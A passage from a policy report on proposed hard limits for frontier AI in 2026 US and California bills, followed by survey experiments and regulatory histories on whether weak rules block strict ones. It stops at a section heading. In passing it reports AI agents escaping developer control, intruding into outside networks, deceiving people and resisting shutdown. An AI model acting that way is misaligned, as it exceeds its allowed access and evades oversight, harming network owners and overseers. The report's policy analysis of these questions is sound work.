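Doubts about state power do not explain the European Union's choice, because the EU can regulate its whole market and has a specialist AI Office. Company resistance explains it only partly. France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct in 2023, which many people saw as protecting European developers such as Mistral, but the EU still adopted binding duties and a power to withdraw models. Developers in California and New York, by contrast, avoided the bans on release entirely.

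The lack of evidence and the difficulty of drawing a line could explain the choice in both places. European negotiators settled the model rules in 2023, when the worst harms were still hypothetical. They created a scientific panel to flag risky models that the compute threshold misses, and the Code of Practice later let developers define acceptable risk. Lawmakers would have had less reason to leave the limit to companies if they had known where to set it.

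American and European governments also both fear falling behind, although the Europeans worry about the United States as well as China. Together, these explanations account fairly well for why neither the EU nor the American states have set capability red lines or compute caps. They do not explain why the EU can order a dangerous model off its market while the states cannot. The best explanations for that difference come from American politics: a governor's veto, a negotiation in New York, and amendments that California's legislators made to satisfy opponents.

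## What hard limits did legislators propose in 2026?

In September 2026, two members of Congress proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause on work above 10^25 operations. In December, a California senator proposed letting the state limit how much computing power the fastest-moving AI companies use to build more capable models. The transparency laws contain no such limits, and none of these proposals has become law.

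By mid-September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Few of these bills would prohibit any action by a developer. The table shows the main proposals that would, including one from a company.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who decides | How the restriction ends |
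|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Congress, with a new department to enforce it | It is permanent |
| The same bill: the pause | Work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | Congress | The new department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Heavy use of compute to build more capable models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The office reviews its limits every quarter |
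| McNerney's bill in California | Development of recursive self-improvement | The legislature | It is temporary |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Building new AI data centres | Congress | A later law expressly ends it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Releasing an advanced model that has not gone through federal testing | The Department of Energy | The developer takes part in the testing |
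| Amodei's principles | Risky training, and immediate use of a much stronger model to build the next | The government | For the second restriction, after perhaps 60 to 90 days |

### Which models would a superintelligence ban cover?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Its penalties are far harsher than those in any frontier AI law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators and compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

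Whether these penalties apply depends on the definition of superintelligence, which is broader in the sponsors' summary than in the bill they introduced. The summary includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

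The original wording might have banned a product already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term roughly means AI that matches humans at most tasks, so by OpenAI's own description, Astra would have been very close to what the wording banned, if not covered by it.

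Under the narrower wording, a model would have to outperform humans, not just match them. A court would still have to decide which humans to compare the model with and how to count domains. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored more than twice as high as human experts on the virology questions described earlier. Today's best models probably beat an average adult on most written tests but probably do not beat specialists at most of their work. A prosecutor would therefore compare the model with average adults, while the company would compare it with specialists.

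The bill's other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No model is known to have this ability, so the definition would not cover any model now on sale. It would also be nearly impossible to apply in advance, because nobody can safely test for the ability. The sponsors' summary includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one form of disempowerment. The word "undermining" could extend the definition to much weaker systems, such as one that is good at breaking into government networks.

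Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reports. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The ban is the closest any American bill has come to listing capability red lines, and its list resembles the one the scientists agreed on in Beijing.

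Read literally, the list would cover most leading models. OpenAI already treats all three GPT-5.6 models as able to help novices create biological threats. Any capable language model can deceive people in the ordinary sense, by writing persuasive falsehoods. Self-modification is less clear. Models that run on their developers' servers usually cannot access their own weights, but an agent with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions and the software it works with.

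It is less clear what would happen to a model with one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban, whereas Stan describes a model's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The sponsors' summary suggests a graduated response, in which the new agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction only of superintelligence. Developers could accept that more easily than an immediate ban, but it assumes they can remove a capability, when often they can only train the model not to use it.

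### A pause with no end date

The pause would probably affect developers sooner than the ban, because applying it doesn't require deciding what counts as superintelligence. It would immediately cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a level that dozens of models had probably passed by mid-2025, so it would stop every leading company's next generation of models.

The imaginary company from the start of this account is planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the limit, so it could not begin during the pause. An approval regime would then replace the pause. The company would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public.

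The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and nobody knows when that would happen. A president who opposed the law could delay it by nominating nobody to run the department, Congress could underfund the department, and companies or campaigners could challenge its rules in court. A president who wanted to end the pause quickly could instead staff the department with allies and have them write weak rules. Unlike the moratorium in Miotti's draft treaty, the pause could end without evidence that anyone has learned to build advanced AI safely.

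Sanders had already proposed a moratorium that would be even harder to end. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on 25 March and announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. The moratorium would also cover upgrades, and it would end only if the later law "expressly terminates" it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress could not agree on AI legislation, the moratorium would stay in place indefinitely. It would limit the growth of computing power but not how companies use the chips they already have, so a laboratory could still train a model above 10^25 operations after it passed.

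Another objection to the September bill is that a pause would deprive people of the benefits of better models. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about possible medical breakthroughs. His reply is partly convincing, because specialised scientific models usually need much less than 10^25 operations, so work on them could continue. But general-purpose models now do a good deal of scientific work, and the bill would hold back the next ones for as long as the pause lasted.

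Another worry is that development would move abroad. In response, the bill would direct the United States to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere and to use tools such as export controls against countries or companies that might build it. Export controls could slow foreign developers that depend on American chips, though Chinese developers have kept producing strong models under them. The sponsors' plan is more convincing for the long term than for the first year, when American companies would have stopped and negotiations might not have begun.

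Few other parliaments are close to joining such a ban. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

The sponsors mainly argue that the companies have already conceded the danger. Sanders said that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, also cites the companies' past pledges to halt development. Casar added that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

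Employees at several leading developers endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. But the Alliance for Secure AI, Brendan Steinhauser's AI safety campaign group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill has little chance of winning over Senator Ted Cruz if even this group finds it too strong.

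### Capping the share of compute in California

On 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27. It targets recursive self-improvement by limiting how companies divide their computing power. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

The bill has a disclosure half and a limiting half. Large developers would publish monthly reports showing how they split their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could then do several things that no American official can do today. It could

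- limit the compute that goes into research and development on frontier models
- restrict the use of AI to automate AI research
- require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks
- delay a company's internal use of a new model

The power over internal use would fill a gap, since OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July intrusion. Bonta, whose office sued OpenAI in November over the intrusion, supports SB 27 as a way to address the problems behind the lawsuit. Bonta said OpenAI has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they got into outside networks (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

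Accounts of the bill differ on whether the cap would apply automatically. That article describes a standing limit on the share of compute a company can devote to self-improvement, plus a waiting period before it can use a new model internally to train others, with the state adjusting both every quarter. But Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, describes a power the state could use only after finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control it. Data Governance Signal, which draws on Becker's press release, also reports that the state would have to make certain findings before acting, and adds that officials would first have to review less burdensome options.

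The account in which SB 27 requires findings is probably accurate. This requirement makes the bill a weaker limit than headlines suggest, because companies would start out unrestricted and the state would have to build a case. Companies could challenge the findings in court, and a period of rapid self-improvement might end before a judge ruled. The requirement also makes the bill easier to defend, since the state would be limiting research based on evidence rather than a guess.

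Unlike a cap on the size of a training run, a cap on a share of compute rises as a company buys more chips. If the state allowed a company to use 30 percent of its compute to build more capable models, a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could use 300,000 of them for that work, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about ten days. Buying another million chips would double its allowance. The office would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute steady.

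The percentage would also depend on how companies label their work. Testing models for dangerous abilities and studying why they misbehave both reduce risk, but the results can also help engineers make the next model stronger. Every company near its limit would have a reason to label such work as safety, so the independent evaluators would need to understand the research as well as count the chips. Becker has not yet settled what the evaluation would cost.

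He said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. This limit partly addresses the criticism that regulation helps incumbents. A share-based cap on every company would be hardest on a new one with few customers, because almost all of its compute goes to research, while a large company also uses compute to serve millions of users. Limiting the bill to five companies would exempt the new company, at least until it starts to catch up.

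The five companies could move their data centres to another state fairly easily, but their researchers, offices and customers would be harder to move, and a cap on each company's total compute would make the location of its chips matter less. California would still have no practical way to enforce a cap against a developer in China. Bonta argues for going ahead because the industry is based in California and he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress. Becker wants the state to be able to "throttle it back" before explosive growth in capabilities outruns human control.

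### A pause on self-improving AI, and other bills from the same day

Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Another of his bills would require continuous human oversight of AI development by the outside evaluators created under an earlier California law he wrote. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package that also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

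McNerney's pause could take effect sooner than Becker's limits because it would not make officials prove that AI progress had become dangerous. But it depends even more on a definition, that of "recursive self-improvement." AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and if the term covers that work, the pause would stop it now. If it covers only a system that builds its successor with no human involved, the pause might start too late to matter. Becker's bill avoids some of this difficulty because officials can reduce the compute behind automated research without deciding exactly when it becomes self-improvement.

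These were among more than a dozen AI bills that day, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Others would place state evaluators inside large laboratories and impose criminal liability on developers whose models escape human control. The criminal bill would punish developers only after a model escaped, leaving them free to take the risk. That may deter a cautious executive, but it would do little to deter one who sincerely believes the model is under control, as OpenAI's staff apparently did when they let their evaluation continue in June.

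### Stop orders and testing in Congress

Other federal proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would let development continue until a government body ordered it to stop. This makes the Act much easier to support than a pause, but officials would need to learn of a danger in time. OpenAI's security tool flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the company's agents reached Hugging Face, and officials could have ordered a stop only if someone had passed on the warning. Under California's 15-day reporting deadline, the warning could have arrived too late.

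In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to release an advanced AI system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. New York's filing condition has a similar structure but requires far less, and the fine for ignoring it is $1,000 a day.

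This comes close to an approval regime, because developers would have to meet the programme's demands before release. The stated aim is more modest. According to the text on congress.wiki, the programme is meant to give Congress the empirical data it needs to oversee AI and "data-driven options for managing emerging risks". Hawley and Blumenthal therefore wanted a hard condition on release so that evidence could be collected for later rules. That answers the argument that governments know too little to regulate, and does so more directly than a law that relies on companies' own reports.

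Stan reports that negotiators in the bipartisan Senate talks that stalled in September were considering a duty of care, which would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, cites two Senate aides who said the legislation would have involved federal courts. A judge is slower than a regulator and has no staff of AI experts, but companies may find a judge easier to accept because they can contest the evidence in front of someone who does not work for the president.

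### What Anthropic's chief executive would accept

Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a pause but wants binding limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing the frontier of AI.

The first three would mainly produce information, though embedded evaluators would go well beyond the audits in Illinois because they would have access similar to an employee's. The other two would restrict development by letting the government block risky training and by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

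If each model helped build a much stronger successor and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The wait would hardly affect companies that already take several months over each major model. It would slow them down significantly only if AI research sped up sharply, which is when the rule's supporters want it to apply. A fixed cap on compute, by contrast, would have its full effect from the first day.

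The weak point is the phrase "much stronger", because a developer could release its improvements in small steps and argue that none was large enough to trigger the waiting period. Lawmakers would have to measure progress from the last model that completed the wait, using a test that the developer could not easily manipulate. The version of Becker's bill with a waiting period would face the same problem.

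Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The concern about authoritarian states is a serious objection to a pause in one country, but much weaker against an agreement that China also joins. Amodei himself supports coordination with China and welcomes the incident-reporting hotline that the White House has set up with Beijing. The strength of the argument from benefits depends on how long the pause lasts, because delaying a medical advance by a year is harmful but not obviously worse than the risks he describes.

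Amodei's third reason is the one he and Sanders really disagree about. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That leaves the judgment with the company, whereas Sanders would make the government decide. Anthropic had also dropped its formal commitment to pause only nine months before Amodei published the essay.

Anthropic had also drafted its own bill in October, reportedly with narrower triggers for government action than the essay, which proposed a general power to block risky training. Narrower triggers are easier for a company to plan around and more likely to miss a danger that nobody listed.

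David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. It has some merit, because Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily, and a law requiring them would cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. Slowing frontier development also helps the companies that are already ahead.

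But the charge fits some limits much better than others. Amodei's wait would fall on the leading companies, since it applies to those with much stronger models to deploy. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could protect those companies more, if they could keep selling their existing models while it stopped newcomers from building anything comparable. Sanders calls the companies' owners oligarchs and is plainly not trying to help them, so a sponsor's motives are a poor guide to who would gain. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

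### After the November elections

None of the federal bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any that haven't passed will then lapse, and Sanders, Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs. In September, the Associated Press judged the superintelligence ban unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and members had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

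After the elections, Trump can still veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. He has said he wants to encourage AI, so a hard limit would need either his support or a bipartisan two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline for a broad AI safety bill, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Members must still turn the outline into a bill before Congress can vote on it.

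The next presidential race may matter more than the midterms did. Several possible 2028 candidates have released AI proposals, including Newsom and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore. Axios wrote that even if the Sanders bill failed, it showed that he saw an audience for much more aggressive policy.

California is the more likely place for a hard limit to pass. Newsom and his successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, have both expressed support for new AI measures. But Becerra might still veto SB 27, as Newsom did with a bill that the legislature had passed by a wide margin. If SB 27 followed SB 53's timetable, it would reach Becerra in about September 2027 and take effect the following January. The legislature has not yet considered it, and both earlier California bills lost their strictest provisions in committee.

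## Do weak rules make strict ones harder to pass? Evidence from other fields

Lawmakers in other fields have often passed a weak rule first and a strict one later, with gaps of two and a half to forty years in some well-known cases. Survey experiments give some support to the fear that weak rules block strict ones, because people often back a costly policy less when they can also choose a cheap one. But the histories suggest that much depends on how the weak rule is designed and who benefits from it.

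### How a weak rule could block a strict one

Political scientists study lock-in as a form of path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses "path dependence" for a process in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative gets harder over time.

Pierson illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, one more red ball raises the chance only to 50.05 percent. The early draws therefore largely settle the final mix, which could be almost any ratio. He adds that the locked-in outcome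 may be worse in the long run than one people passed over.

Laws can work in a similar way. Companies spend money complying with a law, and a different rule would waste some of that spending. Auditors, compliance staff and trade groups come to depend on the existing rule and defend it. The public may assume that because a law exists, somebody has dealt with the problem. Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies change later politics partly by creating resources and incentives and partly by giving people cues about how to interpret events.

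Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence. Formal institutions resist change, people in power can use it to increase their advantage, and the results of a policy are often so ambiguous that its failure is hard to see. But he also describes a looser meaning of path dependence, in which an early step can provoke a reaction in another direction, as a weak rule might if it failed in public.

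### How a weak rule could prepare for a strict one

Climate researchers call the stepping-stone theory "policy sequencing." In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues describe a series of policies, each of which removes or lowers a barrier to a stricter successor. They developed the idea in a 2018 journal article, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*. The barriers they discuss are high costs, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will benefit without doing their share. Lowering one barrier lets a government tighten its policy only until it meets the next one.

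Early subsidies for solar power can make panels cheaper and create companies that want more climate policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. An early rule can also give an agency time to hire experts, collect data and earn trust. In *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argue that California and the European Union overcame some of the political resistance to climate policy this way. They also warn that the approach can cost too much and cause its own lock-in.

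Strict rules can also spread from one government to another. US law lets California seek permission to set stricter vehicle pollution standards than the federal ones, and other states may copy them. Pahle and colleagues describe how this has repeatedly led to tighter federal standards. They also suggest that differing state rules can hamper trade enough that companies come to want a national rule.

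Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* reports that nearly two-thirds of the 54 jurisdictions that put a price on carbon before 2013 had first adopted policies to support renewable energy. That fits the sequencing theory, but it is weak evidence without a comparison, because the figure would be the same even if most places with renewable energy policies never adopted a carbon price.

Pahle and colleagues also describe a case where sequencing went wrong. German renewable energy companies owed much of their growth to subsidies, and the researchers cite anecdotal evidence that these companies became a significant force against stricter carbon pricing because it would have replaced the subsidies. Lock-in and sequencing therefore work in much the same way. In both, the first rule creates groups that benefit from it, and the difference is whether those groups would also benefit from the second rule.

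Even a successful first step may not reduce how strict the later policy has to be. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, simulated American climate policy and compared starting with subsidies to starting with penalties. To reach the same long-term result, the subsidies-first strategy still needed later penalties of a similar size, though the early subsidies could make those penalties easier to pass.

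### Does a cheap option reduce support for a costly one?

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran the most detailed experiments on this question. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they write that they had heard people suggest nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them, as substitutes for stronger policies. They wanted to know whether offering a nudge reduced support for a stronger policy. The nudge they tested would have electricity companies enrol customers in a green energy plan unless the customers opted out. The stronger policy was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions.

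Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the first experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to decide only whether to introduce the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

| What participants saw | People compared | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support for the tax with the nudge available, or after it |
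|---|---|---|---|
| Tax described mildly | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same experiment, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as painful | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Tax described as painful, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| The same tax, with a nudge about pensions instead | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| One policy before the other | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| One before the other, alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
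| One before the other, new sample | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Chance could explain each of the three drops of ten points or less. Together, though, the experiments on climate policy show a clear effect of 0.3 standard deviations. That is fairly small by the usual conventions in psychology, but in one experiment the effect was enough to turn a majority for the tax into a minority.

The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not lower support for the nudge. Outside climate policy, first considering a nudge to save for retirement also lowered support for expanding Social Security, the American public pension system, from 59 percent to 41 percent.

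More than half of the policy school alumni had worked in roles that influenced public policy, and this experienced subgroup also supported the tax less after considering the nudge.

The researchers think people want a painless solution. Participants tended to rate the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, 60 percent of people who considered the nudge first supported the tax. Support was 72 percent among those who also learned how little the nudge would achieve, and 73 percent among those who learned that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither piece of information significantly changed support for the nudge. A government could therefore introduce a weak policy without losing support for a strong one, at least if it admits how weak the first policy is.

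People's own efforts can have a similar effect. Seth Werfel surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan for *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). He asked a randomly chosen group of them to report how they had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down. That group was less likely to support a tax increase on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more to save energy. Werfel argues that reporting their efforts made people feel that society had already made enough progress.

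Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. This lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture, and was more likely to do so than to lower their support for biodiversity policies.

Other researchers have found little or no harm. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. This fits the carbon tax experiments, where making the tax seem cheaper removed the effect. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small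 actions as steps towards a larger goal so that people don't mistake them for the whole solution.

### What happens when companies regulate themselves?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments in which they described voluntary programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials. Companies in these programmes limited their own environmental harm. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

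This is more worrying than the results for household behaviour, because activists and officials are the people who would normally push for a stricter law. It also suggests that an industry has a reason to bring its most reluctant members into a voluntary programme. Malhotra's summary for Stanford GSB (2019) gives a possible example from finance. Stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall sharply, may discourage governments from imposing stricter measures.

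A voluntary programme can still do some good while it delays a law. In the mathematical model from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves the cost of administering public rules but also delays them. Whether society gains depends on how much harm occurs during the delay.

These experiments cannot show how a legislature would behave. Participants answered surveys, usually about an imaginary choice, whereas legislators face lobbyists, party leaders and elections, and may return to a subject several times over many years. The experiments are also better at detecting lock-in than stepping stones. A survey can measure whether a weak policy makes people complacent, but it ends long before a new agency could collect data or a company could develop a cheaper product, so only the histories can show those effects.

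### Six histories

| Weak rule | Later limit | Gap | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug labelling law, 1906 | Safety review before sale, 1938 | 32 years | A medicine killed more than 100 people |
| Safety review, 1938 | Approval and proof of effectiveness, 1962 | 24 years | Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad |
| US trans-fat labels, required in 2003 | Order against the main source of trans fat, 2015 | 12 years | Petitions, a lawsuit and growing scientific evidence |
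| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 years | Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Major reform, 2016 | 40 years | States passed their own rules and industry wanted uniform ones |
| US Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | None in the programme itself | 40 years so far | No change of this kind |

Pahle and colleagues propose a useful test for cases like these. To show that one policy led to another, a researcher must identify a barrier, explain how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result, not just that it came later. They admit that this is very difficult in practice.

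### Medicines: two disasters and an agency with a plan

The American food and drug law of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products and made manufacturers disclose ingredients such as alcohol, opium and cocaine. It did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. The Supreme Court weakened the law in 1911 by ruling that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims about curing disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended fraud.

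Some manufacturers printed on their labels that they guaranteed their medicines under the 1906 law. Customers could easily think the government had approved these medicines, which is the kind of false reassurance that the theory of lock-in predicts. Officials eventually stopped the practice.

The law also helped create an agency that wanted more power. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew out of the office that enforced the 1906 act, and by 1933 it was backing a bill to replace it. The bill stalled in Congress for years. In the autumn of 1937, a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it to. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none.

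Congress passed the new law in June 1938. Companies now had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used this power to keep asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, and so kept it off the American market. When the public learned in 1962 that the drug had harmed thousands of babies abroad, Congress revived and strengthened a drug bill that had been weakened. Companies then had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it.

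This history partly meets Pahle and colleagues' test. The early laws created an agency with the expertise to draft stricter ones and, in Kelsey's case, to show that reviewing drugs before sale could save people. But that agency could not get its bill through Congress without a disaster. The weak law left Americans exposed for 32 years, and nobody can know whether Congress would have acted sooner if it had not passed the 1906 law.

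### Trans fat: labels made the ban cheaper

Artificial trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. In 2003, the FDA ordered food companies to list trans fat on nutrition labels from January 2006. Many changed their recipes so they could list zero trans fat, and the FDA later estimated that Americans' trans fat intake fell by 78 percent between 2003 and 2012. In 2015, the agency decided that partially hydrogenated oils, the main artificial source, were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and gave companies until June 2018 to stop adding them to most foods.

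Trans fat labeling is the clearest case of a disclosure rule making a later limit easier to pass. By 2015, companies had found substitutes, and much of the industry had little to lose from a ban. The FDA could also use its existing power over food additives, so it did not need a new act of Congress. It still needed some pressure. Campaigners had petitioned for limits for years, and the scientist Fred Kummerow sued the FDA in 2013 for failing to answer his petition. The FDA proposed the ban three months later.

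Denmark put a strict limit on artificial trans fat in 2003, the same year the United States chose labels, and Danish companies found substitutes too. If the United States had also set a limit then, it might have prevented many heart attacks. The label made the American ban easier, but the Danish example suggests it was not necessary.

### The ozone layer: a treaty built for tightening

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research the ozone layer and share information about it. The convention did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals thought to be destroying the layer. Negotiators had failed to agree on limits, so they scheduled further talks and aimed to finish a protocol by 1987.

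Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The ozone hole added to the alarm, but it was not the formal basis for the limits because scientists had not yet settled its cause.

Industry had also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could develop substitutes, but few customers would buy them while cheaper CFCs remained legal. A strict rule would therefore create a market for them. Kelsey has applied her idea of a green spiral to the ozone negotiations, and DuPont's shift fits it well.

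The protocol was designed to be tightened. Its members can vote by qualified majority to deepen the cuts for chemicals it already covers, without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought that date forward to 1996.

The Vienna Convention still wasn't the only reason stricter rules followed. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before that weak treaty. The ban gave American companies experience with substitutes and a reason to want foreign competitors to face similar rules.

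### Chemicals: a weak law that lasted forty years

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict dangerous chemicals, which made it stronger on paper than a labelling law, but that power was very hard to use. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without a safety review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with it. The EPA also needed some evidence of danger before it could order a company to test a chemical, even though testing was often the only way to get that evidence.

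In 1989, after a decade of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos under a 1976 law. A federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for the next 25 years. Congress had been far more effective when it acted directly in the same law, which named one group of chemicals, PCBs, and ordered an end to making them.

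The exemption for existing chemicals resembles what Pahle and colleagues call a "bad lock-in". They point out that environmental laws often apply strict standards only to new sources of pollution, and that exemptions for existing sources are hard to reverse. The owner of each exempt product would lose money if the exemption ended, while the people who would benefit may not know they are at risk.

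The 2016 reform came from several pressures rather than a single disaster. States had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, Europe had passed a stricter law, and the public had lost confidence in the federal system. The main chemical industry group came to support reform partly because it wanted one national rule instead of many state ones, much as Pahle and colleagues would predict. The new law dropped the "least burdensome" test and made the EPA review existing chemicals, but in return it limited states' power to set their own rules. In 2024, the EPA finally banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the country.

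### Toxic releases: disclosure that stayed disclosure

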